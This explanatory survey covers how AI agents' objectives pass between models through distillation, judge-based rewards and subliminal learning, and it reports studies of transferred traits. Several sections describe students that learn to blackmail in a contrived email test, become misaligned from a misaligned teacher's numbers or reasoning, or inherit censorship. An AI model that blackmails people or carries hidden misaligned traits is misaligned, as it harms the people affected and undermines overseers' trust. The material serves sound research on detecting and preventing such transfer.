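# How AI agents' objectives form through training on other agents' outputs

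## What an objective is, and how one model's output enters another's training

An AI system's objective is whatever its behaviour reliably selects for. Observers infer it from the system's choices, and it can differ from what the developers intended. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, once shaped those choices mainly with text and judgements from people. Other models now supply much of the text and many of the judgements. When a model works as an agent, taking actions such as searching, buying or sending messages over several steps, other models may also be its partners and competitors. A preference in one system can therefore end up in another without anyone deciding to put it there.

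### How a language model learns

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The vocabulary usually contains on the order of ten thousand tokens, according to *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026). To write a response, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

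In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer takes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a system that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name and then fragments of web pages, while a model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

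Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example prompts and responses. The loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of it, so that the model learns to produce responses and not questions. When another model wrote the responses, that model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. For a prompt x and a teacher's response y, the imitation loss is

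loss = −log p_student(y | x)

where p_student(y | x) is the probability that the student currently gives to exactly that response. Suppose the teacher's response has three tokens, the last of them a brand name, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The product is 0.02 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is 3.9. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.12 and the loss falls to 2.1. Most of that gain came from the brand name. Averaged over many of the teacher's responses, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and nothing in the formula separates the parts of a response that the developer cared about from the teacher's incidental habits.

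Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces its own responses, called rollouts, some procedure scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a reward model, a model trained to score outputs. The usual objective is to choose the model π that maximises

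E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that π generates, r(x, y) is its score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) defines it as the average, over π's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a paper on training with rewards from an AI, uses the same objective and explains that the penalty is meant to preserve what the model already knows and to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality that the scores should measure.

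At the exact optimum, the odds of response a over response b are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((r_a − r_b)/β). If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response ends up with 73 percent of their combined probability when β = 1 and 98 percent when β = 0.25. If the two score the same, their odds stay as they were in the reference model. Reinforcement learning that reached its optimum would therefore preserve any preference from an earlier training stage that has no effect on the reward.

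### Four routes from one agent to another

A user might ask a shopping assistant, a language model that finds and buys products, for running shoes under $100 and say nothing more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that people who delegate economic choices cannot specify their preferences in advance for every decision. How the assistant makes the choices the user left open depends on its training, and other agents can affect that training in four ways.

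The most direct route is for the student to imitate text that another model wrote. For example, a larger model writes thousands of shopping conversations, and the assistant's developer fine-tunes the assistant on them. If the teacher tends to name Brand A when two shoes are equally good, the student's loss falls as it learns to do the same. This route has grown quickly. According to Lambert, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about ten thousand fine-tuning examples, mainly written by people, while Tülu 3, an open recipe of 2024, used about a million, mostly synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Several recent recipes end with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and is trained to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on it. Kimi K3 used nine specialist teachers at this stage, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each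 used more than ten. A model can also train on text from its own earlier versions, which over repeated rounds creates a self-consuming loop. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose visible content is unrelated to that trait, so a brand preference could pass through text that never mentions shoes or brands.

The second route is through scores. A judge model rates each of the assistant's recommendations, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards whatever earns a high rating. The assistant isn't trained on any text the judge writes, but the judge's biases still strongly affect what it learns. If the judge adds half a point to any answer that sounds confident, then with β = 0.25 the formula above multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e², or about 7.4.

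The behaviour of partners and opponents can change what training favours even when the reward rule stays fixed. For example, the assistant might learn by bargaining with seller agents that are also learning. Asking for a discount takes $5 worth of time and saves $20 if the seller agrees. While sellers agree 40 percent of the time, asking gains $3 on average, and the assistant learns to haggle. If the sellers learn to agree only 10 percent of the time, asking loses $3 on average, and the assistant learns to pay the listed price under the same reward rule.

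The fourth route is messages at run time, which can affect the assistant's behaviour before any training. For example, a seller's agent may tell the assistant that experienced runners choose Brand A. The assistant's parameters stay the same, but its next tokens now depend on text that includes this message, and it may repeat the claim to its user. If the developer later collects such conversations as fine-tuning data, the seller's claim becomes text to imitate, and the next assistant may favour Brand A even when no seller is present.

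*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, describes an agent's goals as generalisations from six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards used in alignment training, the examples and rewards used in later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the user's prompt and the environment. Another model can contribute to each of these sources.

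### Three grades of evidence for an objective

If the new assistant seems to favour Brand A, how much we can infer about its objective depends on how it shows that preference.

A stated preference is the weakest evidence. The experimenter asks the model a question and counts its answers, or reads off the probability of an answer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) does this with questions about, for example, the model's favourite colour. The method takes little effort to run or repeat, but *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that answers to survey-style questions often differ from what models actually do.

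A behavioural disposition is a tendency that appears across situations unlike the training data. For example, the assistant might learn only from conversations about shoes but still favour Brand A when it drafts a gift guide or sorts customer reviews. One way to look for dispositions is to make models act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the one it picked. In one experiment, every model chose between 900 pairs of questions, with the order randomised within each pair. A statistical model turned these choices into one score per type of question, correcting for any habit of picking the first option. The gap between the most and least favoured types was typically over 600 points on the chess Elo scale, which corresponds to choosing the favoured type 97 percent of the time. All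 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. However, these results don't show that a model has a goal, because it gives up little by choosing one task over another.

A pursued goal is an outcome that a system works towards over several steps while giving up other rewards. For example, an assistant has a pursued goal if it keeps searching for a shop with Brand A in stock and accepts a lower score for overspending to buy it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) borrowed this logic from animal research to test Anthropic's models. They put the models in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held topics in which the model had earlier expressed interest, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. After letting the models explore freely, they attached costs and rewards to the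 options and tracked how the choices changed. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated, more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The costs were hypothetical and existed only inside a game, so the study is more an example of how to run the test than a demonstration that language models pursue goals while giving up other rewards.

Behaviour needs interpretation even when an agent gives something up to pursue an outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, which compares an agent's actions with the best possible actions for a candidate goal, and notes that an agent that falls short may have the goal but lack the ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that goal-directedness has no objective measure and reflects only how well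 a formal model fits a system. Someone who defines an objective through behaviour can accept most of this. On that definition, the claim that an assistant "selects for Brand A" is a summary of its choices, and it is useful if it predicts choices that nobody has yet observed.

All three grades also need a baseline, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat. A control student, trained in the same way on data from a teacher without the trait, provides one. Say the assistant names Brand A in 10 percent of answers before training and in 30 percent after training on data from a teacher that favours the brand. If the control student reaches 22 percent, the teacher's preference explains only 8 of the 20 added points, and the rest came from the training itself. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) cautions that even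 data from an unmodified teacher can shift a student. *A balloon effect* (2026) uses a paired design, in which two teachers favour different animals, such as a raven and a snail, and measures transfer as the difference between their students.

The choice of control also determines what an experiment can show. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students trained on the output of a teacher instructed to love cats named a cat as an animal they love in 42 percent of answers, against 8 percent for the original model. Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats did so in 39 percent of answers, so what passed to the students was mostly the topic. With only the original model as a control, the result would have looked like the transfer of a preference.

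### Why training data leave the objective open

If Brand A makes the cheapest suitable shoe in every training conversation, an assistant that selects the cheapest suitable shoe and one that selects Brand A give identical responses, so they have identical losses and rewards. Their responses differ only once Brand A raises its prices and is no longer the cheapest. To distinguish the two assistants during training, the developer has to anticipate this confusion and include conversations in which another brand makes the cheapest suitable shoe. Adding more conversations of the original kind would not help.

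Watching the finished system has a similar limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that even when an agent chooses optimally, its past behaviour is not enough to fully predict what it will do in a new environment, because different internal models of the world can produce the same actions. Its mathematical results put bounds on the agent's beliefs but don't identify them exactly.

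When several objectives fit the training data, something else must determine which one a model learns. Two possible factors are which features that type of network learns most easily and what the model learned in earlier stages of training.

### Goal generalisation in sequential reinforcement learning

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined both in a setting small enough to vary systematically. Their agents were image-processing neural networks that moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a colour and a shape. Reaching this goal earned 1 point and every other move lost 0.1. A goal such as a red cross leaves the objective ambiguous, as the shoes do, because "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward.

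Twelve agents each trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Copies of every agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of eight second goals, which made 108 agents in all. The test measured which of two objects in a maze an agent reached first, over 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

The agents' choices among these unfamiliar pairs were largely consistent, though nothing in the reward required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

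Shape generally drove the choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses over red things, while one trained on a red diamond went for red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. From a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with a distracting second object in the maze, the researchers estimated a strength for each feature:

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
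| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Circle | 2.8 |
| Green | 2.8 |
| Black | 1.6 |
| Hollow diamond | 1.4 |

The paper's text calls black the weakest feature overall, but by these estimates the hollow diamond, which was no agent's goal, is slightly weaker. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents with black goals learned to rely on shape.

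Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. The order of the goals also mattered, but only when they shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed target. If the target is 1, the features are equally strong and all values start at zero, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. In the reverse order, cross ends at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end at 0.5 in either order.

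The order of the training stages had a modest effect. The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that left out the order and 0.204 for a version that included only the last goal. Which goals an agent had trained on earlier therefore mattered much more than their order. The study used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and a single training run per pipeline, and networks of this type are already known to favour shape. Of the three grades, the experiment establishes behavioural dispositions, since the agents walked to the objects they favoured but gave up no competing reward to get there.

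Language models go through more training stages than these agents did, and their features are far harder to list, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a shopping assistant that has learned from a teacher's text to favour Brand A, and is then rewarded for buying cheap Brand A shoes, would come to favour the brand more strongly and would learn less about price than we would predict from the rewards alone.

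## Traits a student picks up from text its teacher wrote

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers to a broad mix of requests. In several experiments from 2026, students still showed the teacher's trait after a filter had removed the visible examples of it. If the teacher favours Brand A, for instance, deleting every conversation in which it praises the brand may not stop a shopping assistant trained on the rest from favouring it too. Keeping the relevant prompts and having a different model answer them worked much better.

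### Three traits of Gemini

Much of the evidence concerns Google's Gemini models. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets scored similarly on tests of cheating, harmful requests and rule-breaking under pressure. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families, and one reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning may do little for safety. Still, if Gemini acquires these behaviours by the end of SFT, the SFT data are a natural place to look for their source.

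In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied three "hereditary" traits that Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but comparison models did not. To measure negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another language model score the emotional intensity of its replies from 0 to 10. To measure doubt about the date, they gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it questioned whether the year was really 2026. The third trait was blackmail in a contrived test, in which a model with access to a company's email finds compromising information about someone whose plans conflict with its goals.

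The method needs a second model that lacks the traits, and the team chose Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and paired them with four sets of responses. One was the original set in the Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three were new sets written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set and repeated the three tests. Because the student and the prompts were the same every time, any difference had to come from the responses.

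The student both doubted the date and blackmailed more often after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses than after training on the original Olmo responses. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses also tended to score high or low when their teachers did. The match was loose, since students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts, and the source of the responses made little difference. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's pretrained model scored well below Gemini's after both had trained on Olmo data.

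A model may also fail to blackmail because it doesn't notice the opportunity, which is probably why Olmo 3 itself never does it. The team had a rater check whether each model recognised the opportunity in its written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo data recognised it slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did recognise it, so missed opportunities don't fully explain its lower blackmail rate.

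The blackmail result shows a behavioural disposition, the second of the three grades of evidence, because the general prompts in the training data look nothing like the test. It is weak evidence that the model is pursuing a goal, since the scenario is artificial and the model may be treating it as fiction.

### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

To find out which responses carried the traits, the researchers trained students on mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's responses. When they chose between the two at random for each prompt, the students' doubt about the date grew smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini responses and varied more erratically.

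An automated rater then sorted the prompts by what the responses contained. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and for 540, one of them involved roleplay. The team used the date group to study doubt about the date and the roleplay group to study blackmail, with four training runs for each:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Result |
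|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | The trait appears |
| None, prompts deleted | Olmo's | The trait stays low |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | The trait disappears |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | The trait remains |

In the last two rows, the students in the date experiment trained on the same 9,266 Gemini responses. One of them also trained on 734 Olmo responses to the date prompts, and only that student stopped doubting the date. Deleting the date prompts removed the clearest examples of doubt from the other student's training but gave it nothing to learn in their place. According to the team, neighbouring behaviour then shapes how the student responds to those prompts.

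Similarly, once every mention of Brand A is filtered out, the shopping assistant's data would no longer show how to choose between two equally good shoes from different brands. The assistant might then rely on another trait it learned from the teacher, such as a preference for heavily advertised products, and still recommend Brand A. Adding conversations in which another model chooses between the shoes on price would give it a different rule to learn.

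The team also swapped the responses in other groups of prompts, such as those where a response was a refusal or mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. Almost every swap affected the student's blackmail rate, but doubt about the date changed no more than the size of the group would predict. In one run, Gemini's responses to 89 safety-related prompts, under 1 percent of the data, raised the blackmail rate of a student that otherwise trained on Olmo's responses. The team thinks Gemini has a strong tendency to roleplay, and that a student which learns this tendency will also play the blackmailer. If so, filtering out examples of blackmail would not remove the harmless roleplay that teaches the tendency.

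Rosser and Lee, supervised by two of the DeepMind researchers, found a similar failure in Olmo 3 itself. They scored about 25,000 SFT examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, deleted the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained. For most behaviours, this had little more effect than deleting the same number of examples at random. These behaviours included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Refusal was the main exception.

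Poor detection alone doesn't explain these results. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Their best filter, a language model that read and scored every example, caught 97 percent of the risky ones. Retraining without the examples it flagged reduced harmful answers on unrelated questions from 19 percent to zero. Filtering can work when a behaviour has a narrow source. Most of the behaviours in Olmo didn't seem to have a narrow source, and many appeared even when the researchers trained only on programming problems.

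### A follow-up with open models

Google DeepMind published its experiment as an informal research update. Automated raters produced the scores, nearly all the students started from the same Gemini model, and the researchers guessed which groups of prompts might matter. A reader of the post ran a quick test and found that Google's open Gemma models show doubt about the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen does. That trait may therefore be less specific to Google's models than the researchers assumed.

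An independent researcher has since repeated the main steps with open models, using teachers and students from different companies. The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every run of the test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 5 percent of runs before training and in 26 percent after training on Gemma's responses to 20,000 Olmo prompts. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved roleplay left the rate at 26 percent. When a Qwen model that rarely blackmails answered those prompts instead, the rate fell to 9 percent. The trait didn't pass to a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, which blackmailed in at most 1 percent of runs after the same kind of training.

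The researcher also tested political censorship, with a Qwen model as the teacher. Qwen denied about 44 percent of documented facts on topics that are sensitive in China, while a small pretrained Llama model denied about 1 percent. The researcher removed the only 4 of Qwen's 20,000 responses that touched on such topics, but after training on the rest, the Llama student still denied about 35 percent of the facts. Adding responses to 660 prompts about China lowered this to about 5 percent when a more honest model wrote them, and raised it to 48 percent when Qwen did. The remaining original responses may still contain a subtler source of the censorship, such as Qwen's treatment of politics in general.

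The company CTGT reports the opposite result for censorship. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and concluded that Chinese models don't necessarily pass on Chinese political ideas. However, CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes a student that learned a finance task from data much narrower than 20,000 general prompts. OpenAI had also already trained that student, GPT-OSS, as an assistant, while the Llama student had only been pretrained. Either difference could explain why the censorship didn't transfer, so the two results are compatible.

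The follow-up's result on negative emotion differs from DeepMind's. A pretrained Qwen student trained on responses from Gemma 3 27B showed more negative emotion than a control student trained on Llama's responses, even after a filter had removed every response with any sign of it. A stricter filter removed 1,988 responses instead of 1,011, but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. Both scores are low and mostly reflect mild remarks. The teacher may have had little effect in DeepMind's experiment because the student, a Gemini model, already had some of this tendency from pretraining.

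### What fills the gap

If a trait remains after the examples of it are deleted, the student must be getting it from somewhere else. It may fall back on its pretraining where the SFT data don't show how to behave. DeepMind's four training runs are evidence against this explanation for blackmail and doubt about the date. Two of the students had the same pretraining and no date prompts, but only the one trained on Gemini's other responses doubted the date, so the doubt came from those responses. Pretraining remains a plausible source of negative emotion, which depended more on the prompts and the pretrained model than on the teacher.

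Another possibility is that the student infers a whole character, or persona, from the teacher's text. On this view, which the DeepMind team calls the persona selection model, the student infers what sort of assistant would have written the responses and adopts that assistant's traits, including ones the responses never show. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, gives a similar explanation for why models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing, even when every training example looks harmless.

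Simple arithmetic shows how a persona could get past a filter. Suppose the student starts with even odds between two characters, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't. If each of the 9,266 ordinary Gemini responses is 0.1 percent more probable coming from the doubter, together they raise the odds of the doubter to 1.001^9266, or about 10,500 to 1, though no single response would look suspicious. If the training data also includes 734 responses that accept the date, each 2 percent less probable coming from the doubter, the odds become about 260 to 1 against the doubter. Deleting those 734 prompts instead would leave the odds at about 10,500 to 1 in the doubter's favour.

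Taken literally, this model also predicts a fairly abrupt switch. If Olmo's responses counted against the doubter as strongly as Gemini's counted for it, raising Gemini's share of 10,000 responses from 40 to 60 percent would raise the doubter's probability from 12 to 88 percent. In the experiment, doubt about the date grew smoothly instead. DeepMind counts this as mild evidence for a persona-like explanation, because smooth growth suggests that more data increases some continuous quantity. But many small habits, each learned separately, would produce the same pattern.

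Those small habits are the simplest explanation. The teacher's other responses may contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to catch. For example, a response that is needlessly cautious about recent events could teach the student to doubt the date without mentioning a date. The link between roleplay and blackmail also fits this explanation, since the student seems to extend a harmless habit to a harmful case. The follow-up makes the most basic version less likely, because doubling the number of deleted responses barely reduced negative emotion. It also counts against one version of the persona explanation, in which the student identifies as Gemma and acts accordingly. After the researcher removed every response that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative.

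DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely cause because its teacher and student started from different initial weights. Anthropic reported that effect only between models with the same base model, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it much weaker across models. Some form of generalisation from the teacher's remaining responses is therefore a more likely explanation, at least for blackmail and doubt about the date. It isn't yet clear from the data whether the student learns a persona or a collection of mild habits. However, the three traits responded very differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single "Gemini persona" that accounts for all of them.

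### Opinions in the training data

The same questions arise for a model's opinions, and here researchers can build teachers whose leanings they know in advance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. They fine-tuned pretrained models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Their agreement score is

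agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the majority answer of group 1 and group 2. A model that sides with Democrats on 120 questions, with Republicans on 60 and with neither on 20 scores 120/180, or 0.67. If 60 percent of its training examples gave the Democratic answer, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.07.

Liu and colleagues compared SFT alone with four longer training sequences that added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or both. DPO trains a model to give a chosen answer a higher probability than a rejected one. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. All five sequences amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered, though less when the models reasoned before answering. On other questions, the models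 shifted in the same direction but by less.

The researchers then tested whether these leanings pass to students through ordinary tasks. For each pair of groups and each training sequence, they picked two Llama teachers with opposite leanings. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: common-sense puzzles, multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics. The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and Olmo models on these answers. They measured transfer as the difference in agreement score between the students of the two opposed teachers. *A balloon effect* used a similar paired design.

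This difference was positive for every training sequence, dataset, pair of groups and student model, but its size varied considerably. It was smallest for the Qwen student, and smaller for teachers trained with SFT then DPO than for those trained with SFT then GRPO. As in the follow-up on censorship, a student from another model family can pick up a leaning from answers that don't discuss the subject. This result is weaker evidence about objectives than the blackmail test, because multiple-choice survey answers are only stated preferences.

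Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the leanings, and training on contrary examples again worked. They began with eleven models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of answers from both sides returned all of them to neutral. DPO on an even mixture barely changed the models' leanings, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. For some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture made the most partisan models neutral.

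Earlier leanings also affected models that ended up with similar scores, much as earlier goals did in Brown and Young's mazes. In one test, the researchers told models to disregard their earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic from the start switched on 14 percent of the questions where they had sided with Democrats, while those that had started out neutral switched on 39 percent. In another test, the researchers scaled back the last training stage's changes to the models' parameters. Models that had moved from Republican to Democratic switched on 59 percent of such questions, while those that had been Democratic throughout switched on 1 percent. A developer who checks only the final answers would miss this difference.

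### Passing on wanted behaviour

Developers can also make deliberate use of how much a student picks up from its teacher. The DeepMind team suggests that once a teacher has learned a wanted behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass that behaviour on to later models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe these experiments as part of a programme that works with the Gemini developers to bring such methods into production.

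In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers wrote a short document listing the traits they wanted and had Gemini 3.1 Pro invent situations in which each trait would matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered with the relevant trait in its system prompt and revised its answer in a separate conversation. The researchers removed the system prompt, so the student, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the behaviour without the instruction that had produced it. They also filtered out unrealistic answers and trained the student on the rest, mixed with ordinary SFT data.

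The training conversations were single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice. The student was then tested in four quite different settings: a simulated therapy client with escalating delusions, tasks that reward breaking rules, an email scenario that threatens the model's autonomy, and five-turn conversations with an auditor trying to provoke violations. SFT on the teacher's answers produced mild to significant improvements in all four, with little change in general ability. Because the student's new traits carried over to these settings, they count as behavioural dispositions.

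The team also tried a stage before SFT that trained the model on invented articles, emails and forum posts about a Gemini with these traits. This made the model much better at naming the traits, but early versions didn't reliably act on them in conversation, so a test that asked only which values matter would have overstated the stage's success. With better documents, the stage also improved results on most of the behavioural tests. Anthropic has trained its Claude models on similar material, including fictional stories, on the grounds that documents can show careful reasoning about principles more freely than chats can.

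The student picked up unwanted habits along with the intended traits. To teach it to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the team generated examples in which the assistant did so. Each example was reasonable, but the student began asking for clarification on questions as simple as "What is 1+1?". Filtering again gave only partial control. When the team removed examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, the student's use of such openings fell from 52 to 41 percent. Removing examples that opened with emotional validation reduced that habit from 26 to 20 percent. Before training on a batch of data, the researchers now have a language model search it for patterns that recur too often.

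## Transfer through data unrelated to the trait

A response that is needlessly cautious about recent events contains at least a trace of the teacher's doubt, which a better filter might catch. But a student can also come to share a teacher's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher wrote, and nobody has found a trace of the preference in those lists. Subliminal learning, as this effect is called, is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights (the network's parameters). When they start from different weights, it is usually much weaker but doesn't always disappear, which makes it harder to rule out as the source of Gemini's traits.

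### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) first described the effect. The researchers told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers, which gave completions such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered out every completion that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked about its favourite animal in many different ways, this student chose owls considerably more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers that the original model had written without the instruction. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues) reports a 60 percent success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

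The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. These results all measure stated preferences, because the experimenters asked a question and counted the answers.

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers. Students trained on numbers from these teachers became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only examples that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. This is a behavioural disposition, since open-ended questions are nothing like the mathematics in the training data. It isn't evidence that the student was pursuing a goal, because it didn't have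 to give anything up to give a harmful answer. Traits also passed through computer code.

The researchers checked whether the filters had missed hidden references to the trait. They searched the data by hand, used language models as classifiers and showed the data to a model in its prompt, but none of these methods reliably detected the trait. The cases where the trait did not transfer are stronger evidence against hidden references. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. If the numbers had referred to owls, a different model should have been able to learn from them too. Among the OpenAI models, the trait transferred between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to a shared checkpoint, a saved version of a model from which both probably continued training.

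Other groups have reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely between traits and models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), animal preferences transferred through eight new kinds of task, but when the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100 percent and a preference for giraffes not at all. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, had teachers paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Students acquired the teacher's preference for an animal even when the text expressed dislike of it.

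### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first step of a student's training. A network with parameters θ produces outputs f(θ) on a given input. The student and teacher both start with parameters θ₀, and the teacher acquires the trait through a small change d, which makes its parameters θ₀ + d. The Jacobian J is a table of the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd.

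Suppose the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

loss = ½ |f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)|²

At the start, the difference inside the bars is about −Jd, so the gradient of the loss is −JᵀJd. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient. With learning rate η, the student's first step is

step = η JᵀJd

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

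d · step = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²

A positive inner product means that two changes point in broadly the same direction. Since a square cannot be negative, the student never steps in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data.

If a network has one output and two parameters, with J = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0), the teacher's change raises the output by Jd = 1, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd = (1, 2). The student changes its second parameter twice as much as its first, although the teacher changed only the first. Raising either parameter raises the output, and the training data don't show which one the teacher changed. If training continues until the outputs match, the student's total change is (0.2, 0.4), because 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. Its loss is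 then zero, although it has changed the first parameter only a fifth as much as the teacher did.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a student acquires the whole trait. The trait could even weaken in the student. If its strength were the first parameter minus the second, it would have risen by 1 in the teacher and fallen by 0.2 in the student. This can't happen on a small enough first step if the teacher's change was a plain gradient step towards the trait, because d then points in the direction in which the trait grows fastest. But real teachers usually go through many steps of more complicated training.

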